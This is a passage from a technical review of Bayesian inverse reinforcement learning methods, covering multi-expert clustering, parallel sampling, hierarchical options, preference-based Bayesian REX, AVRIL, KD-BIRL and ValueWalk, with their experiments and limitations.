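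### What the grouping achieved

Choi and Kim tested the method on an 8-by-8 grid with 16 weights, three experts and 40-step trajectories. With few trajectories per expert, it did about as well as running Bayesian IRL on each trajectory separately. With more trajectories, it lost less value than either the separate runs or an older clustering method based on expectation-maximization (EM). The EM method alternates between estimating which group each trajectory belongs to and refitting each group's reward, and the user has to choose a maximum number of groups.

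The sampler's estimates also settled much sooner than EM's, because EM solves a complete IRL problem for every group in each round, while the sampler takes only one gradient-guided step. The comparison measured how quickly the estimated rewards became good, but not how well the samples covered the posterior.

In a highway simulator, one driver liked to go fast in the left lane, another liked to go fast in the right lane, and a third drove slowly and tried to hit other cars. With three trajectories from each driver, the sampler found 3.1 to 3.3 groups on average, depending on the prior, and its value loss was about 0.35, compared with 0.52 for separate runs. EM did worst when Choi and Kim set its maximum number of groups to three, the correct number. It got stuck at 2.2 groups on average, with a value loss of 4.53. With a maximum of six, the loss was 0.89.

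The samples can also help estimate the reward of a driver the program has not seen before. Choi and Kim take a weighted average of the groups' sampled rewards and the MAP estimate from the new trajectory alone. Each group's reward is weighted in proportion to the group's size and to how well that reward explains the new trajectory. On the highway, this reduced the value lost from 0.41 to about 0.3. The method probably exaggerates the chance that the new driver belongs to no known group, because it calculates that chance from a reward chosen to fit the new trajectory. Under the model, it should average over all the rewards in the prior, most of which fit badly.

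The largest environment was the video game Mario Bros., with four styles of play and three trajectories of each. The method put one of the 12 trajectories in the wrong player's group and split another player's three trajectories between two groups. Choi and Kim had a simulator of the game but not its transition probabilities, so they used an IRL method that needs no model of the environment. The Mario result therefore supports the grouping method, but does not show that their sampler can handle planning in a huge state space.

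### Splitting the sampler across processors

In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) tried to speed up this kind of model by running it on several processor cores. They used a 10-by-10 version of the coloured-object grid, with 16 features and two simulated experts, one who liked red objects and one who liked blue. Each expert supplied ten trajectories of 20 steps.

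The ordinary serial version took 134 seconds for 500 sweeps and sorted all 20 trajectories correctly, for an adjusted Rand index of 1.000 (1 is perfect clustering and 0 is what chance would give). This running time is slow for 100 states, partly because the assignment rule compares the existing groups with a freshly drawn reward for each trajectory. A sweep therefore involves about 20 new planning problems, compared with about four under Choi and Kim's rule.

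A sampler can find the perfect grouping without exploring the rewards. Katupilla and Lakshminath call the recovered weights accurate, but by their own measure the true and estimated weights, scaled to length 1, were 1.355 apart on average, close to the 1.414 between two perpendicular vectors of that length. Some of this error is harmless, because the grid contained no blue or yellow objects and the weights on those colours could not affect behaviour. The step size is a likely cause of the rest. Each proposal changes a weight by about 0.01, so even if the program accepted every proposal, 500 sweeps would typically move a weight by only 0.22, while the prior has a standard deviation of 1. Moving a distance of 1 would take about 10,000 sweeps, or 45 minutes.

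The grouping may not have settled either. With the same settings, another run ended with three groups after 300 sweeps and scored 0.458.

In the parallel version, each worker process takes a share of the trajectories and runs a full sweep on them, and the program then merges the results. Katupilla and Lakshminath timed 100 sweeps:

| Workers | Seconds | Speed-up | Clustering score |
|---|---|---|---|
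| 1 | 41.15 | 1.00 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 14.91 | 2.76 | 0.905 |
| 4 | 9.70 | 4.24 | 0.457 |
| 8 | 8.58 | 4.79 | 0.140 |
| 16 | 10.28 | 4.00 | 0.035 |

The speed-up is relative to the parallel program with one worker. Compared with the serial program, which averaged 27 seconds per 100 sweeps, eight workers were only about three times as fast. With 16 workers, each had so little to do that coordinating them took more time than the extra workers saved.

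The clustering score collapsed because the program treats groups from two workers as the same only if all their weights agree to within $10^{-6}$. Each worker also updates the weights independently, by random amounts about 10,000 times that tolerance, so a single accepted update is enough to make one group look like two. With 16 workers, the program ended up with 16 to 18 groups for 20 trajectories, which is almost no grouping.

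Katupilla and Lakshminath propose, but did not test, having one process make all the weight updates and send the results to the workers, which would only reassign trajectories. This would stop the weights from drifting apart and let each update use all of a group's trajectories instead of one worker's share.

Two workers could still open new groups at the same time. Williamson, Dubey and Xing (2012), in *Exact and Efficient Parallel Inference for Nonparametric Mixture Models*, pointed out that there is no clear way to decide whether to merge such groups. Each assignment in the Chinese restaurant process also depends on all the others, so workers that reassign trajectories simultaneously use out-of-date counts.

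Williamson and colleagues offered an exact alternative that keeps each group on a single processor and occasionally moves whole groups between processors. Gal and Ghahramani (2014), in *Pitfalls in the use of Parallel Inference for the Dirichlet Process*, found it impractical because the data end up very unevenly spread across processors. The problem would be severe in this experiment, because at most two processors would have trajectories to work on once the sampler had found the two experts. Planning for different groups in parallel is safer, since the groups' weights are independent given the assignments, but it cannot use more processors than there are groups and proposals.

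More computation would probably not have helped with a third expert, who liked black objects. The score fell to 0.58 on the original grid. That grid had no blue objects, so the expert who liked blue only avoided red. On another grid with all three colours, the score was 0.48, and the sampler kept merging two of the experts because their paths overlapped too much.

### Larger models return to point estimates

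Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the Chinese restaurant process but represented the rewards with neural networks. They considered MCMC too slow and variational inference too restrictive for so many parameters, so they used a form of EM that samples the groups and returns a single network for each reward. The program must still solve a planning problem for a candidate new group for every trajectory in every pass, so a pass over 1,000 trajectories requires solving more than 1,000 planning problems.

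A single expert can also change goals partway through a task. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) treats this case together with that of several experts. If the change depends on what happened earlier, the state has to include some history. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) gives the example of mice in a maze with 127 locations. A model that tracks two successive locations has $127^2 = 16{,}129$ states, and solving the linear equations for a policy takes about 2 million times as many operations as it does when the model tracks only one.

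Sheng and colleagues avoid this by handling the memory with a small recurrent neural network, which takes the mouse's path as input and outputs the probability of each goal at each step. The planning problem therefore still has 127 states. In about five minutes, their program fitted 238 trajectories of 500 steps with three rewards, which corresponded to seeking water, going home and exploring. It took about 12 minutes on video of robot arms, which they converted into 2,048 states.

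They write that earlier Bayesian methods that infer the number of goals "scale poorly". Their method returns one reward per goal with no measure of uncertainty, and the user has to choose the number of goals. On the robot data, the fit to held-out trajectories kept improving up to six goals, the most they tried, but they chose four because the segments were easier to interpret. A Dirichlet process would have given a probability for each number of goals.

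### Experts who plan in routines

In *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cundy and Filan (2018) modeled a single expert as a hierarchical planner, who chooses among multi-step routines as well as single actions. (The hierarchical prior in the taxi study is unrelated.) For example, a driver who knows the way to work may take a passenger to an address near work by driving to work and then going one block west. An observer who assumes the driver plans turn by turn has to explain the detour with a reward, and may conclude that the driver enjoys the streets near work.

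A routine, which researchers call an option, specifies where the expert can start it, what to do in each state, and how likely it is to end in each state. The expert chooses among routines and single actions with a softmax over their Q-values. These Q-values differ slightly from the optimal ones used so far because they are calculated as if the expert's later choices will also follow the softmax.

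The observer sees the actions but not the routines behind them. The likelihood therefore has to add up every sequence of routines that could have produced the actions:

$$P(\text{actions}|R) = \sum_i P(\text{actions}|\text{sequence}_i)\, P(\text{sequence}_i|R).$$

Suppose a driver goes from A through B to C, and has a routine for driving to C. At A, the driver picks the routine with probability 0.5 and a single step to B with probability 0.3. At B, the driver picks the routine with probability 0.5 and a single step to C with probability 0.4. Three sequences fit the path: the routine from A (0.5), two single steps ($0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.12$), and a single step followed by the routine ($0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$). The path's total probability is the sum of these, 0.77.

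Cundy and Filan's program lists all the sequences. They estimate that if there are $m$ landmarks, and the expert can set off for each from $n$ other states, there are $n^m$ sequences. Five landmarks with ten starting states each give 100,000 sequences. If any state can be a destination, the number grows exponentially with the size of the environment.

The program does not actually need the list when it knows the routines. It can keep a running total for each point on the path:

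$$F(t) = \sum_{j<t} F(j) \sum_o P(o|s_j)\, P(s_j \to s_t|o),$$

where $F(0) = 1$, $P(o|s_j)$ is the probability of choosing routine or action $o$ at step $j$, and the last factor is the probability that $o$ then follows the observed path and ends at step $t$. In the example, the total is 0.3 at B and $0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.77$ at C. A path of 20 actions has 524,288 possible divisions into stretches but only 210 pairs of start and end points. Fox, Stoica and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Level Discovery of Deep Options*, had used a similar recursion to learn routines from demonstrations, although they were imitating the expert and did not infer a reward.

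If the routines are unknown, the observer has to infer them too. A deterministic routine assigns one action to each state, so there are $|A|^{|S|}$ of them for $|A|$ actions and $|S|$ states, even before considering where they end. (Cundy and Filan's paper prints the base and the exponent the other way round.) The expert may know any set of these routines, which gives

$$2^{|A|^{|S|}}$$

possible sets. Three states and two actions give 8 routines and 256 sets. With 500 states and six actions, there are about $10^{389}$ routines, and the number of sets is 2 to that power.

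### The taxi gridworld

Cundy and Filan first tested their method on a toy problem in which a simulated taxi moves on a 5-by-5 grid, picks up a passenger at one of four landmarks and delivers the passenger to any of the four. The problem has 500 states, one for each combination of 25 taxi positions, five passenger locations (the four landmarks and the taxi) and four destinations. Thomas Dietterich had invented it for *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, a paper about agents that learn to carry out a task that a designer has split into subtasks.

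Cundy and Filan gave each move a reward of −1, except for moves into up to five cells, which had a reward of 0. The observer had to infer which cells these were. They put the number of candidate rewards at about 6.7 million, which matches the number of ordered lists of up to five cells. The order doesn't affect the reward, so there are only 68,406 different candidates.

They sampled with a variant of PolicyWalk that starts each planning problem from the previous values. When the observer knew the expert's routines, the hierarchical model kept assigning high probability to the true reward as the number of trajectories grew, while the standard model assigned it less and less.

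Cundy and Filan tested unknown routines by allowing the expert up to three routines, each leading to one of 16 cells near the landmarks. After five trajectories, the hierarchical model gave the true reward a probability of 0.55, while the standard model gave it less than 0.03. This is strong evidence that how the expert plans matters, although the simulated expert planned exactly as the hierarchical model assumes.

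Even these restricted routines add a lot of computation. There are 697 sets of up to three destinations, including the empty set. At 10 milliseconds per planning problem, checking all 68,406 rewards would take about 11 minutes if the routines were known, but checking every combination of reward and routines would take five and a half days. Sampling avoids checking them all, but the walk has to explore a space 697 times as large.

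### Wikispeedia

The second test used real players of Wikispeedia, an online game in which people try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking on as few links as possible. Cundy and Filan predicted a player's target from the first few clicks. They assumed a reward of −1 for each click and 20 for reaching the target, so the only unknown part of the reward was which article was the target.

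The simulated player had routines for reaching the articles that appeared most often in the training games, such as "United States" and "Europe". The model fitted the games best with about 150 routines. The program then had to choose between the true target and a random article the same number of clicks away, so guessing would be right half the time. The routines raised its average accuracy from 62 to 66 percent, which was about as good as a method that compares the text of the articles but below the best results from hand-made features.

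The test was feasible because the program could solve one planning problem per possible target in advance and reuse the values for every game. Cundy and Filan left out games in which a player used the back button, because tracking the previous page would have squared the number of states. They also dropped the few paths longer than 20 clicks, which had caused computational difficulties.

Cundy and Filan fixed the 150 routines in advance and did not expect to be able to infer so many. They wrote that their sampler "will not scale to substantially larger latent state spaces" and that listing every plausible sequence is intractable for realistic routines. They hoped that better samplers, variational inference or strong assumptions about human behaviour would help. The running total handles the sequences once the routines are known, but if the routines must be inferred too, there are about $10^{182}$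 ways to choose 150 destinations from even 1,000 articles.

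## Avoiding repeated planning by approximation, 2020 to 2023

Cundy and Filan's taxi problem had 500 states, and a program can plan for that many in milliseconds. An Atari game played from screen images has far too many states to list. Planning in such a game usually means training a neural network by trial and error, which can take hours or days, so a sampler cannot repeat it for thousands of candidate rewards. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers tried to avoid this repeated training by learning from rankings of whole trajectories, by fitting a single Q-function alongside the rewards, and by reusing demonstrations of known rewards.

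### Learning from rankings

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* introduced Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), an early version of which had appeared in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019). The softmax likelihood requires planning because it compares the expert's action with everything else the expert could have done. Bayesian REX compares only recorded trajectories. The observer receives several of these, which may all be poor, and labels that say which of two is better. If $R(\tau)$ is the total reward along trajectory $\tau$, the probability of a label that ranks $\tau_j$ above $\tau_i$ is

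$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j | R) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)} + e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}.$$

Here $\beta$ describes how reliable the labels are instead of how skilled the expert is. With $\beta = 1$, a reward function that gives the two trajectories totals of 2 and 3 assigns probability 0.73 to the correct label. The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all labelled pairs. To compute it, the program only has to add up rewards along the recorded trajectories and does not need the transition probabilities.

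If a neural network represents the reward, the program would still have to run the network on every recorded frame for each proposal. The researchers avoided this by training the network once, freezing all but its last layer, and sampling only the weights $w$ of that layer. The frozen part turns each state into a list of features $\phi(s)$, so that

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{s \in \tau} w^\top \phi(s) = w^\top \Phi_\tau, \qquad \Phi_\tau = \sum_{s \in \tau} \phi(s).$$

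The program computes $\Phi_\tau$ once for each trajectory. After that, each proposal requires one dot product per trajectory. With 12 trajectories and 64 features, this takes 768 multiplications, however long the games are.

Generating 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop. The researchers estimated that a single sample from standard Bayesian IRL would take more than 10 hours of training on a graphics processor, so 100,000 would take over a century.

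Successive samples are still correlated. In most of the games, the walk took 200,000 steps, each changing every weight by about 0.005, and the program rescaled the weight vector to length 1 after each step. If the posterior were flat and the walk accepted every proposal, it would need about 2,500 steps per effective sample, giving only about 80 effective samples in all. This estimate is rough because the real posterior is not flat. A step takes about 3 milliseconds, so running the walk for longer would be easy.

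The researchers tested Bayesian REX on five Atari games. They took 12 trajectories from partly trained game-playing programs, ranked them by their true scores, and gave Bayesian REX the rankings but not the scores. They trained the network to learn features through tasks such as predicting the next state and the number of steps between two frames. They then trained one new game-playing program on the posterior mean reward and another on the MAP reward. The table compares their average scores with those of T-REX, an earlier method that learns a single reward from the same rankings.

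| Game | Best demonstration | Bayesian REX, mean | Bayesian REX, MAP | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 |

Both Bayesian players beat the best demonstration in every game, which would be hard for a method that only copies the demonstrations. The mean did much better than the MAP estimate in Enduro and slightly worse in two games, so these results do not support Choi and Kim's general preference for the MAP estimate. Training each player took 50 million frames, so Bayesian REX still requires planning to use a reward, although it can sample rewards without planning.

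On random 6-by-6 grids with four features, the researchers gave Bayesian REX ranked random trajectories and gave standard Bayesian IRL the same number of optimal ones. With ten trajectories, both lost about 0.02 in value. With two, Bayesian REX lost 1.78 and Bayesian IRL lost 0.04. Two ranked trajectories provide a single comparison, while each expert action provides evidence against all the alternative actions. When both methods received 30 optimal demonstrations, Bayesian REX had to generate random trajectories and rank them below the expert's. It lost 0.034, compared with 0.006 for Bayesian IRL. The researchers concluded that standard Bayesian IRL is the natural choice when there are a few near-optimal demonstrations and planning is fast.

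### What the ranking posterior leaves out

Bayesian REX keeps a joint distribution over the last layer's weights, including their correlations, but treats the features as certain. Anything important that the frozen layers don't capture is therefore absent from every sampled reward. The researchers acknowledged that their safety bounds depend on good features, rapid mixing and accurate rankings.

They tested the bounds by predicting the returns of new policies. For each policy, the program averages the feature totals over 100 games and multiplies the result by each sampled $w$. This gives a distribution of returns, whose 5th percentile serves as a lower bound with 95 percent confidence. One of the policies did nothing, which in some games lets the player survive for a very long time without scoring.

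| Game | Policy | Predicted mean return | Predicted 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Partly trained player | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider | Do nothing | 102.5 | −1,557 | 0 |
| Breakout | Trained on MAP reward | 98.2 | −370 | 401 |
| Breakout | Do nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Seaquest | Partly trained player | 55.8 | 25.3 | 888 |
| Seaquest | Do nothing | 2,472 | 843 | 0 |

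In Beam Rider, doing nothing looks better by mean return, but the 5th percentile shows the risk. A point estimate could not have detected this mistake. In Seaquest, however, doing nothing ranks far above real play even by the 5th percentile. In Breakout, the 5th percentile is lowest for the best player, probably because no demonstration had reached the upper rows of bricks.

Part of the problem is that the trajectories differ in length. Adding a positive constant to every state's reward has no effect under the softmax over Q-values, but it favours longer trajectories in a ranking. Because better players usually survive longer, the labels do little to distinguish a reward for scoring from a reward for staying alive. The idle player in Seaquest survived for 99,994 steps, so even a tiny error in the reward per step becomes a large error in the total. Adding one ranked recording of idle play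 corrected the order in Seaquest, and adding one of each of the two Breakout policies corrected it in Breakout, but someone had to think of those policies first.

### Computing a cautious policy

Posterior samples can also help to choose a policy. Brown and colleagues developed a method that balances a policy's average return over the posterior against its conditional value at risk, which is its average return over the posterior's worst cases.

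Their method describes a policy by its occupancies $u(s,a)$, the expected discounted number of times that it takes each action in each state. The return under a sampled reward $R_i$ is then the dot product $u^\top R_i$. With $N$ samples, the program maximizes

$$\omega\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_i u^\top R_i + (1-\omega)\left(\sigma - \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)N}\sum_i \max(0,\ \sigma - u^\top R_i)\right)$$

over $u$ and $\sigma$. The user chooses $\omega$, which sets the weight on the average return, and $\alpha$, which is 0.95 if the worst 5 percent of cases matter. At the best solution, $\sigma$ is the return that separates those cases from the rest. The occupancies must also be possible in the environment:

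$$\sum_a u(s',a) = p_0(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a} T(s'|s,a)\,u(s,a), \qquad u \ge 0,$$

where $p_0$ gives the probability of starting in each state. This is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves efficiently.

In the two-state example, after one observed "stay", staying in A forever could earn nothing, and leaving immediately could earn only 1. If the apprentice instead leaves A with probability 1/9 at each step, it spends five discounted steps in each state and has an expected return of 5 under either reward. This policy is the best one when $\omega = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.95$.

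Brown and colleagues applied the method to 2,000 posterior samples from a small grid where the only demonstration stayed on white cells. The policy optimized for the mean reward took a shortcut through red cells, whose reward was unknown. A cautious policy, optimized for its return relative to the demonstrator's, went around the red cells.

On a grid with 3,600 states, the linear program took 119 seconds on a laptop, not including the repeated planning needed to find the posterior. In the small example, Brown and colleagues discarded 500 warm-up samples and then kept every fifth, so collecting 2,000 samples would have required solving about 10,500 planning problems. The linear program is therefore practical in environments where collecting the samples may take too much computation.

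### Fitting rewards and Q-values together

*Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Chan and van der Schaar, introduced Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning (AVRIL). The method works from ordinary demonstrations, since preferences are not always available. Chan and van der Schaar were particularly interested in hospital records, where a program cannot experiment on patients to learn what its actions do. AVRIL uses variational inference to fit a simple distribution $q(R)$ to the posterior.

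The usual measure of the mismatch between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if they are identical. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{KL}(q(R)\,\|\,P(R|D)) = \log P(D) - \Big(\mathbb{E}_q[\log P(D|R)] - \text{KL}(q(R)\,\|\,P(R))\Big).$$

$P(D)$ does not depend on $q$, so minimizing the mismatch is the same as maximizing the expression in the large brackets. That expression rewards a $q$ that explains the demonstrations and stays close to the prior. AVRIL uses a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ for each reward, and a neural network produces both numbers from the state. If the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, the KL term for one reward is simply

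$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \log \sigma^2).$$

The likelihood term is harder to compute because it needs the Q-values for every reward that is plausible under $q$. The program would also have to compute how those Q-values change with the reward, which means differentiating through the whole planning process.

AVRIL replaces all of these Q-values with a single second network, $Q_\theta$. Chan and van der Schaar call the idea of fitting one policy and a distribution over rewards together "theoretically suspect", because a Q-function belongs to one reward and cannot represent a whole distribution. They aimed for a policy that reflects the expected reward, and tied the two networks together with the Bellman equation. If the expert takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then $a'$ in $s'$, the Q-network implies a reward of

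$$\delta = Q_\theta(s,a) - \gamma Q_\theta(s',a').$$

In the two-state example, if the Q-value is 9 for going from A to B and 10 in B, the reward in A is $9 - 0.9 \times 10 = 0$. This calculation takes one subtraction, whereas computing Q-values from a reward requires planning.

The implied reward should be likely under $q$, so Chan and van der Schaar set a limit on the average of $-\log q(\delta)$. They then turned this limit into a penalty with strength $\lambda$. The final objective is

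$$\sum_{(s,a,s',a')} \left[\log \frac{e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q_\theta(s,b)}} - \text{KL}\big(q(R(s,a))\,\|\,P(R(s,a))\big) + \lambda \log q(\delta)\right].$$

Training adjusts both networks to maximize this sum. The first term alone would only train $Q_\theta$ to copy the expert. The other two make the copied behaviour consistent with a plausible reward. The Bellman constraint is soft, meaning that violations are allowed but reduce the sum.

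The program needs no simulator or transition probabilities, and it trains the networks only once. Chan and van der Schaar estimate that it is faster than MCMC by a factor roughly equal to the number of samples MCMC would need.

### What determines AVRIL's uncertainty

The width of the approximate reward distribution depends heavily on $\lambda$, which the user chooses. Suppose the Q-values are fixed and each transition has its own $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$. If the implied reward is 0, the best mean is 0 and the best variance is $1 - \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, an implied reward of 1 gives a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.74. When $\lambda$ is above 1, the objective grows without limit as the variance shrinks to zero around the implied reward. In practice, a network shared by many states may not be able to fit every implied reward exactly, which limits how far the variance shrinks.

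The amount of data affects the approximate posterior less than it should, because this objective adds a KL term for every transition, whereas Bayes' rule applies the prior only once. Repeating every demonstration would double the objective and leave its best solution unchanged, even though the extra evidence would normally narrow the true posterior.

AVRIL therefore keeps a mean and a variance for each reward, but does not represent correlations between rewards, multiple peaks in the reward distribution, or any uncertainty about the Q-values. Bajgar and colleagues later found that its 90 percent intervals contained the true reward only 52 percent of the time on small grids.

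Chan and van der Schaar's experiments mostly measured behaviour. They used three standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a jointed arm and landing a spacecraft. They gave the program between 1 and 15 expert trajectories, tested each learned policy in 300 episodes and repeated the process ten times. AVRIL reached the expert's level in all three tasks, though sometimes with more trajectories than methods designed only for imitation.

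They also used intensive-care records from MIMIC-III, a public medical database, to predict each day whether doctors would put a patient on a ventilator. One measure was the probability that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with ventilation than to one without. AVRIL reached 0.917, and five other imitation methods ranged from 0.905 to 0.920. AVRIL had the highest accuracy on this task and on a harder one that also involved predicting antibiotic use.

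To check that the reward was meaningful, they trained a new policy using only AVRIL's learned reward, and it scored 0.904 on the same measure. The reward for ventilation also rose as a patient's blood oxygen fell below average, as expected. These results support the learned reward as a description of what doctors do, but they do not test AVRIL's uncertainty about the reward, because the doctors' true reward is unknown.

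Chan and van der Schaar tested AVRIL's uncertainty estimates only on a small grid, where the standard deviation was highest in places the expert had not visited. That is the right pattern, but they did not compare the size of the uncertainty with a sampled posterior's. They acknowledged that AVRIL is an approximation and that there is room for more exact methods or guarantees on how far it can be from the true posterior.

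### Reusing known rewards

*KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) returned to sampling but replaced the likelihood with an estimate from earlier examples. The method requires demonstrations from several training tasks whose rewards the observer already knows. For example, doctors' notes may record the goals of past treatments, and the observer may want to infer the goals of a new doctor who has treated only a few patients.

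Each of the $m$ training examples is a state, an action and the reward function behind it, $(s_j,a_j,R_j)$. The estimated likelihood of a new observation is

$$\hat P(s,a|R) = \frac{\sum_j K\big((s,a),(s_j,a_j)\big)\,K'(R,R_j)}{\sum_j K'(R,R_j)}.$$

The kernels $K$ and $K'$ are bell-shaped functions that are largest when their two inputs are equal. In effect, the program looks up what experts did under similar rewards and gives more weight to behavior under the most similar rewards. Unlike the softmax, which describes only the experts' choices in a state, the estimate also includes how often they visit that state.

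Suppose the training examples come from the two rewards in the two-state example, with the same number from state A for each reward. The observer wants the probability of "go" under a new reward of 0.2 in A and 0.8 in B. With a kernel of $e^{-2d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between two reward functions, reward 1 gets 92 percent of the weight. The estimated probability of "go" is then $0.92 \times 0.711$, or about 0.65, close to the 0.63 that planning would give. For a reward of 0.5 in both states, the estimate is 0.36 and the true probability is 0.5. This estimate is less accurate because the program averages two known experts who behave very differently, and neither behaves like an expert with the intermediate reward.

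The researchers sampled from the resulting posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses gradients to make longer moves. Since the likelihood contains no Q-values, sampling requires no planning. The samples capture correlations and multiple peaks in the posterior, but that posterior is based on an estimated likelihood, and running the sampler longer does not remove any error in the estimate.

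Mandyam and colleagues prove that, as the numbers of training examples and new demonstrations both go to infinity, their approximate posterior concentrates on rewards that predict the same behaviour as the true reward. The proof requires the training rewards to cover the space of possible rewards, and it does not establish how fast the posterior concentrates.

Covering that space soon becomes impossible. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, five evenly spaced values are enough to get within 0.1 of any value. Covering every combination takes 25 training rewards for two unknowns, 125 for three and about $3 \times 10^{17}$ for 25. The experiments used far fewer:

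| Environment | Unknowns | Training rewards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-by-2 grid | 4 | 2 | Posterior concentrated near the true reward |
| 5-by-5 grid | 25 | 3 | Highest reward in the right cell, errors elsewhere |
| 10-by-10 grid | 2 | 2 | Correct signs and relative sizes |
| Simulated sepsis treatment | 3 | 4 | Lower value loss than AVRIL with little data |

On the 10-by-10 grid, the two unknowns were weights on the agent's coordinates. The sepsis simulator describes each patient with 46 measurements, and a neural network compressed these and the treatment into three features. In both cases, the method could handle a larger environment because it had few unknowns, as in the taxi study. Like Bayesian REX, the method treats the features as certain, and the researchers assumed that their features captured everything relevant.

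In the sepsis tests, the method did better than AVRIL when it had fewer than 1,000 observed actions from the new expert. But it also had the training demonstrations, while AVRIL received at most a prior based on the average and spread of the training rewards. The comparison therefore measures the value of the extra data more than the accuracy of the posterior.

The amount of planning also depends on where those data come from. If a hospital already has suitable records, the observer does not need to plan, although someone must turn the written goals into numerical rewards. Mandyam and colleagues had no such records, so they chose the sepsis rewards themselves and trained an expert policy for each one. Their experiments took about 150 hours of computing time in total. A larger reward space would need many more training rewards, and Bajgar and colleagues concluded that the method "can still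 only address very small problems".

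## Inferring Q-values first and rewards second, 2024 to 2026

The methods of 2020 to 2023 avoided repeated planning by changing the data, the likelihood or the form of the posterior. ValueWalk, which Bajgar and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps ordinary demonstrations, the softmax likelihood and MCMC, and mainly changes the order of the computation. It proposes Q-values and computes the reward from them, whereas PolicyWalk proposes a reward function and then has to find its Q-values.

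### One Bellman step instead of many

Rearranging the Bellman equation gives the reward directly:

$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

Given the Q-values, every term on the right-hand side is known. In the two-state example, Q-values of 9 for going, 8.1 for staying and 10 in B imply rewards of $9 - 0.9 \times 10 = 0$ for going, $8.1 - 0.9 \times 9 = 0$ for staying and $10 - 0.9 \times 10 = 1$ in B. These three values are reward 1 again.

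Calculating rewards from Q-values takes about as much work as one sweep of value iteration. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, that is 4 million operations, compared with 264 million for the 66 sweeps that planning needs at a discount factor of 0.9. The saving is larger for an expert who looks further ahead, because planning then needs more sweeps while the reward calculation still takes one Bellman step. Q-values and reward functions also correspond one to one, so a search over Q-values does not miss any reward function.

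However, demonstrations do not determine the Q-values. Adding 5 to both Q-values in A gives 14 and 13.1, and the expert still goes with probability 0.711, but the implied rewards become 5 for going and 0.5 for staying. If the reward may depend on the action, adding a constant to all the Q-values in any state produces another reward that explains the behaviour equally well.

van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, give an extreme example. Under the maximum entropy model, a reward equal to the logarithm of each action's observed probability explains the behaviour perfectly, whatever the environment looks like. Econometricians who model repeated choices have dealt with this since the 1980s by fixing part of the reward in advance, for example by giving "do nothing" a reward of zero. van der Laan and colleagues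 generalize that approach. They estimate the expert's policy, solve one linear Bellman equation and get a single reward. A Bayesian method uses the prior instead, which gives every candidate a weight.

Earlier IRL work had also used Q-values. In *IQ-Learn*, Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) trained one Q-network on demonstrations and computed the reward from it, even for Atari games. IQ-Learn returns a point estimate, so it does not quantify uncertainty about the reward.

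### How ValueWalk samples

For an environment with a finite list of states, ValueWalk evaluates each proposal in four steps.

1. Take a proposed list of Q-values, one for each state and action.
2. Compute the reward they imply with the rearranged Bellman equation.
3. Compute the prior density of that reward, and the softmax probability of the demonstrations from the Q-values.
4. Multiply the two by a correction factor and use the product in the MCMC acceptance rule.

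Whenever the walk accepts a list of Q-values, the program also records the reward from step 2. These rewards are the samples from the posterior. If the reward depends only on the state, the program instead proposes one value $V^*(s)$ per state, so that there are as many values as rewards.

The correction factor is necessary because the prior describes rewards, while the walk moves among Q-values. A small region of Q-values can correspond to a much smaller region of rewards, and the prior density has to shrink to match:

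$$p_Q(Q) = p_R(R)\,\det(I - \gamma \bar P),$$

where $\bar P$ holds the probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next if the expert takes the best action there. In the two-state example, the determinant is 0.1 if going is best in A and 0.01 if staying is best. Without the factor, the rewards that favour staying would be ten times too likely relative to the others.

Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving out the determinant did not change their samples significantly. This result may depend on the environment. If moves never fail, the determinant is the same for every policy that leads from all states to one terminal goal, so it may hardly matter on a grid with a single goal. The determinant matters a lot in the two-state example, because the expert can settle in either state.

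Computing a determinant takes about as many operations as solving the linear equations for a policy, so doing it at every step would add back much of the computation that the method avoids. But the determinant changes only when the best action changes in some state, so the program can store it between steps, as PolicyWalk does with its coefficients.

These calculations are explicit formulas, so the gradient of the posterior is easy to compute once a smooth average replaces the maximum. ValueWalk uses this gradient for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the current point as a ball on a surface that is low where the posterior density is high. The method gives the ball a random push, follows its path for many small steps and proposes the point where it ends up. That point can be far from the start and still be plausible. Each step needs a new gradient, though, so a sampler that had to plan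 for every gradient would have to plan many times for a single proposal.

Bajgar and colleagues proved that the recorded rewards follow the right distribution. Their proof uses detailed balance, which means that in the long run a walk moves between any two points equally often in each direction. If the walk over Q-values satisfies this condition, so does the implied walk over rewards.

### Time per effective sample

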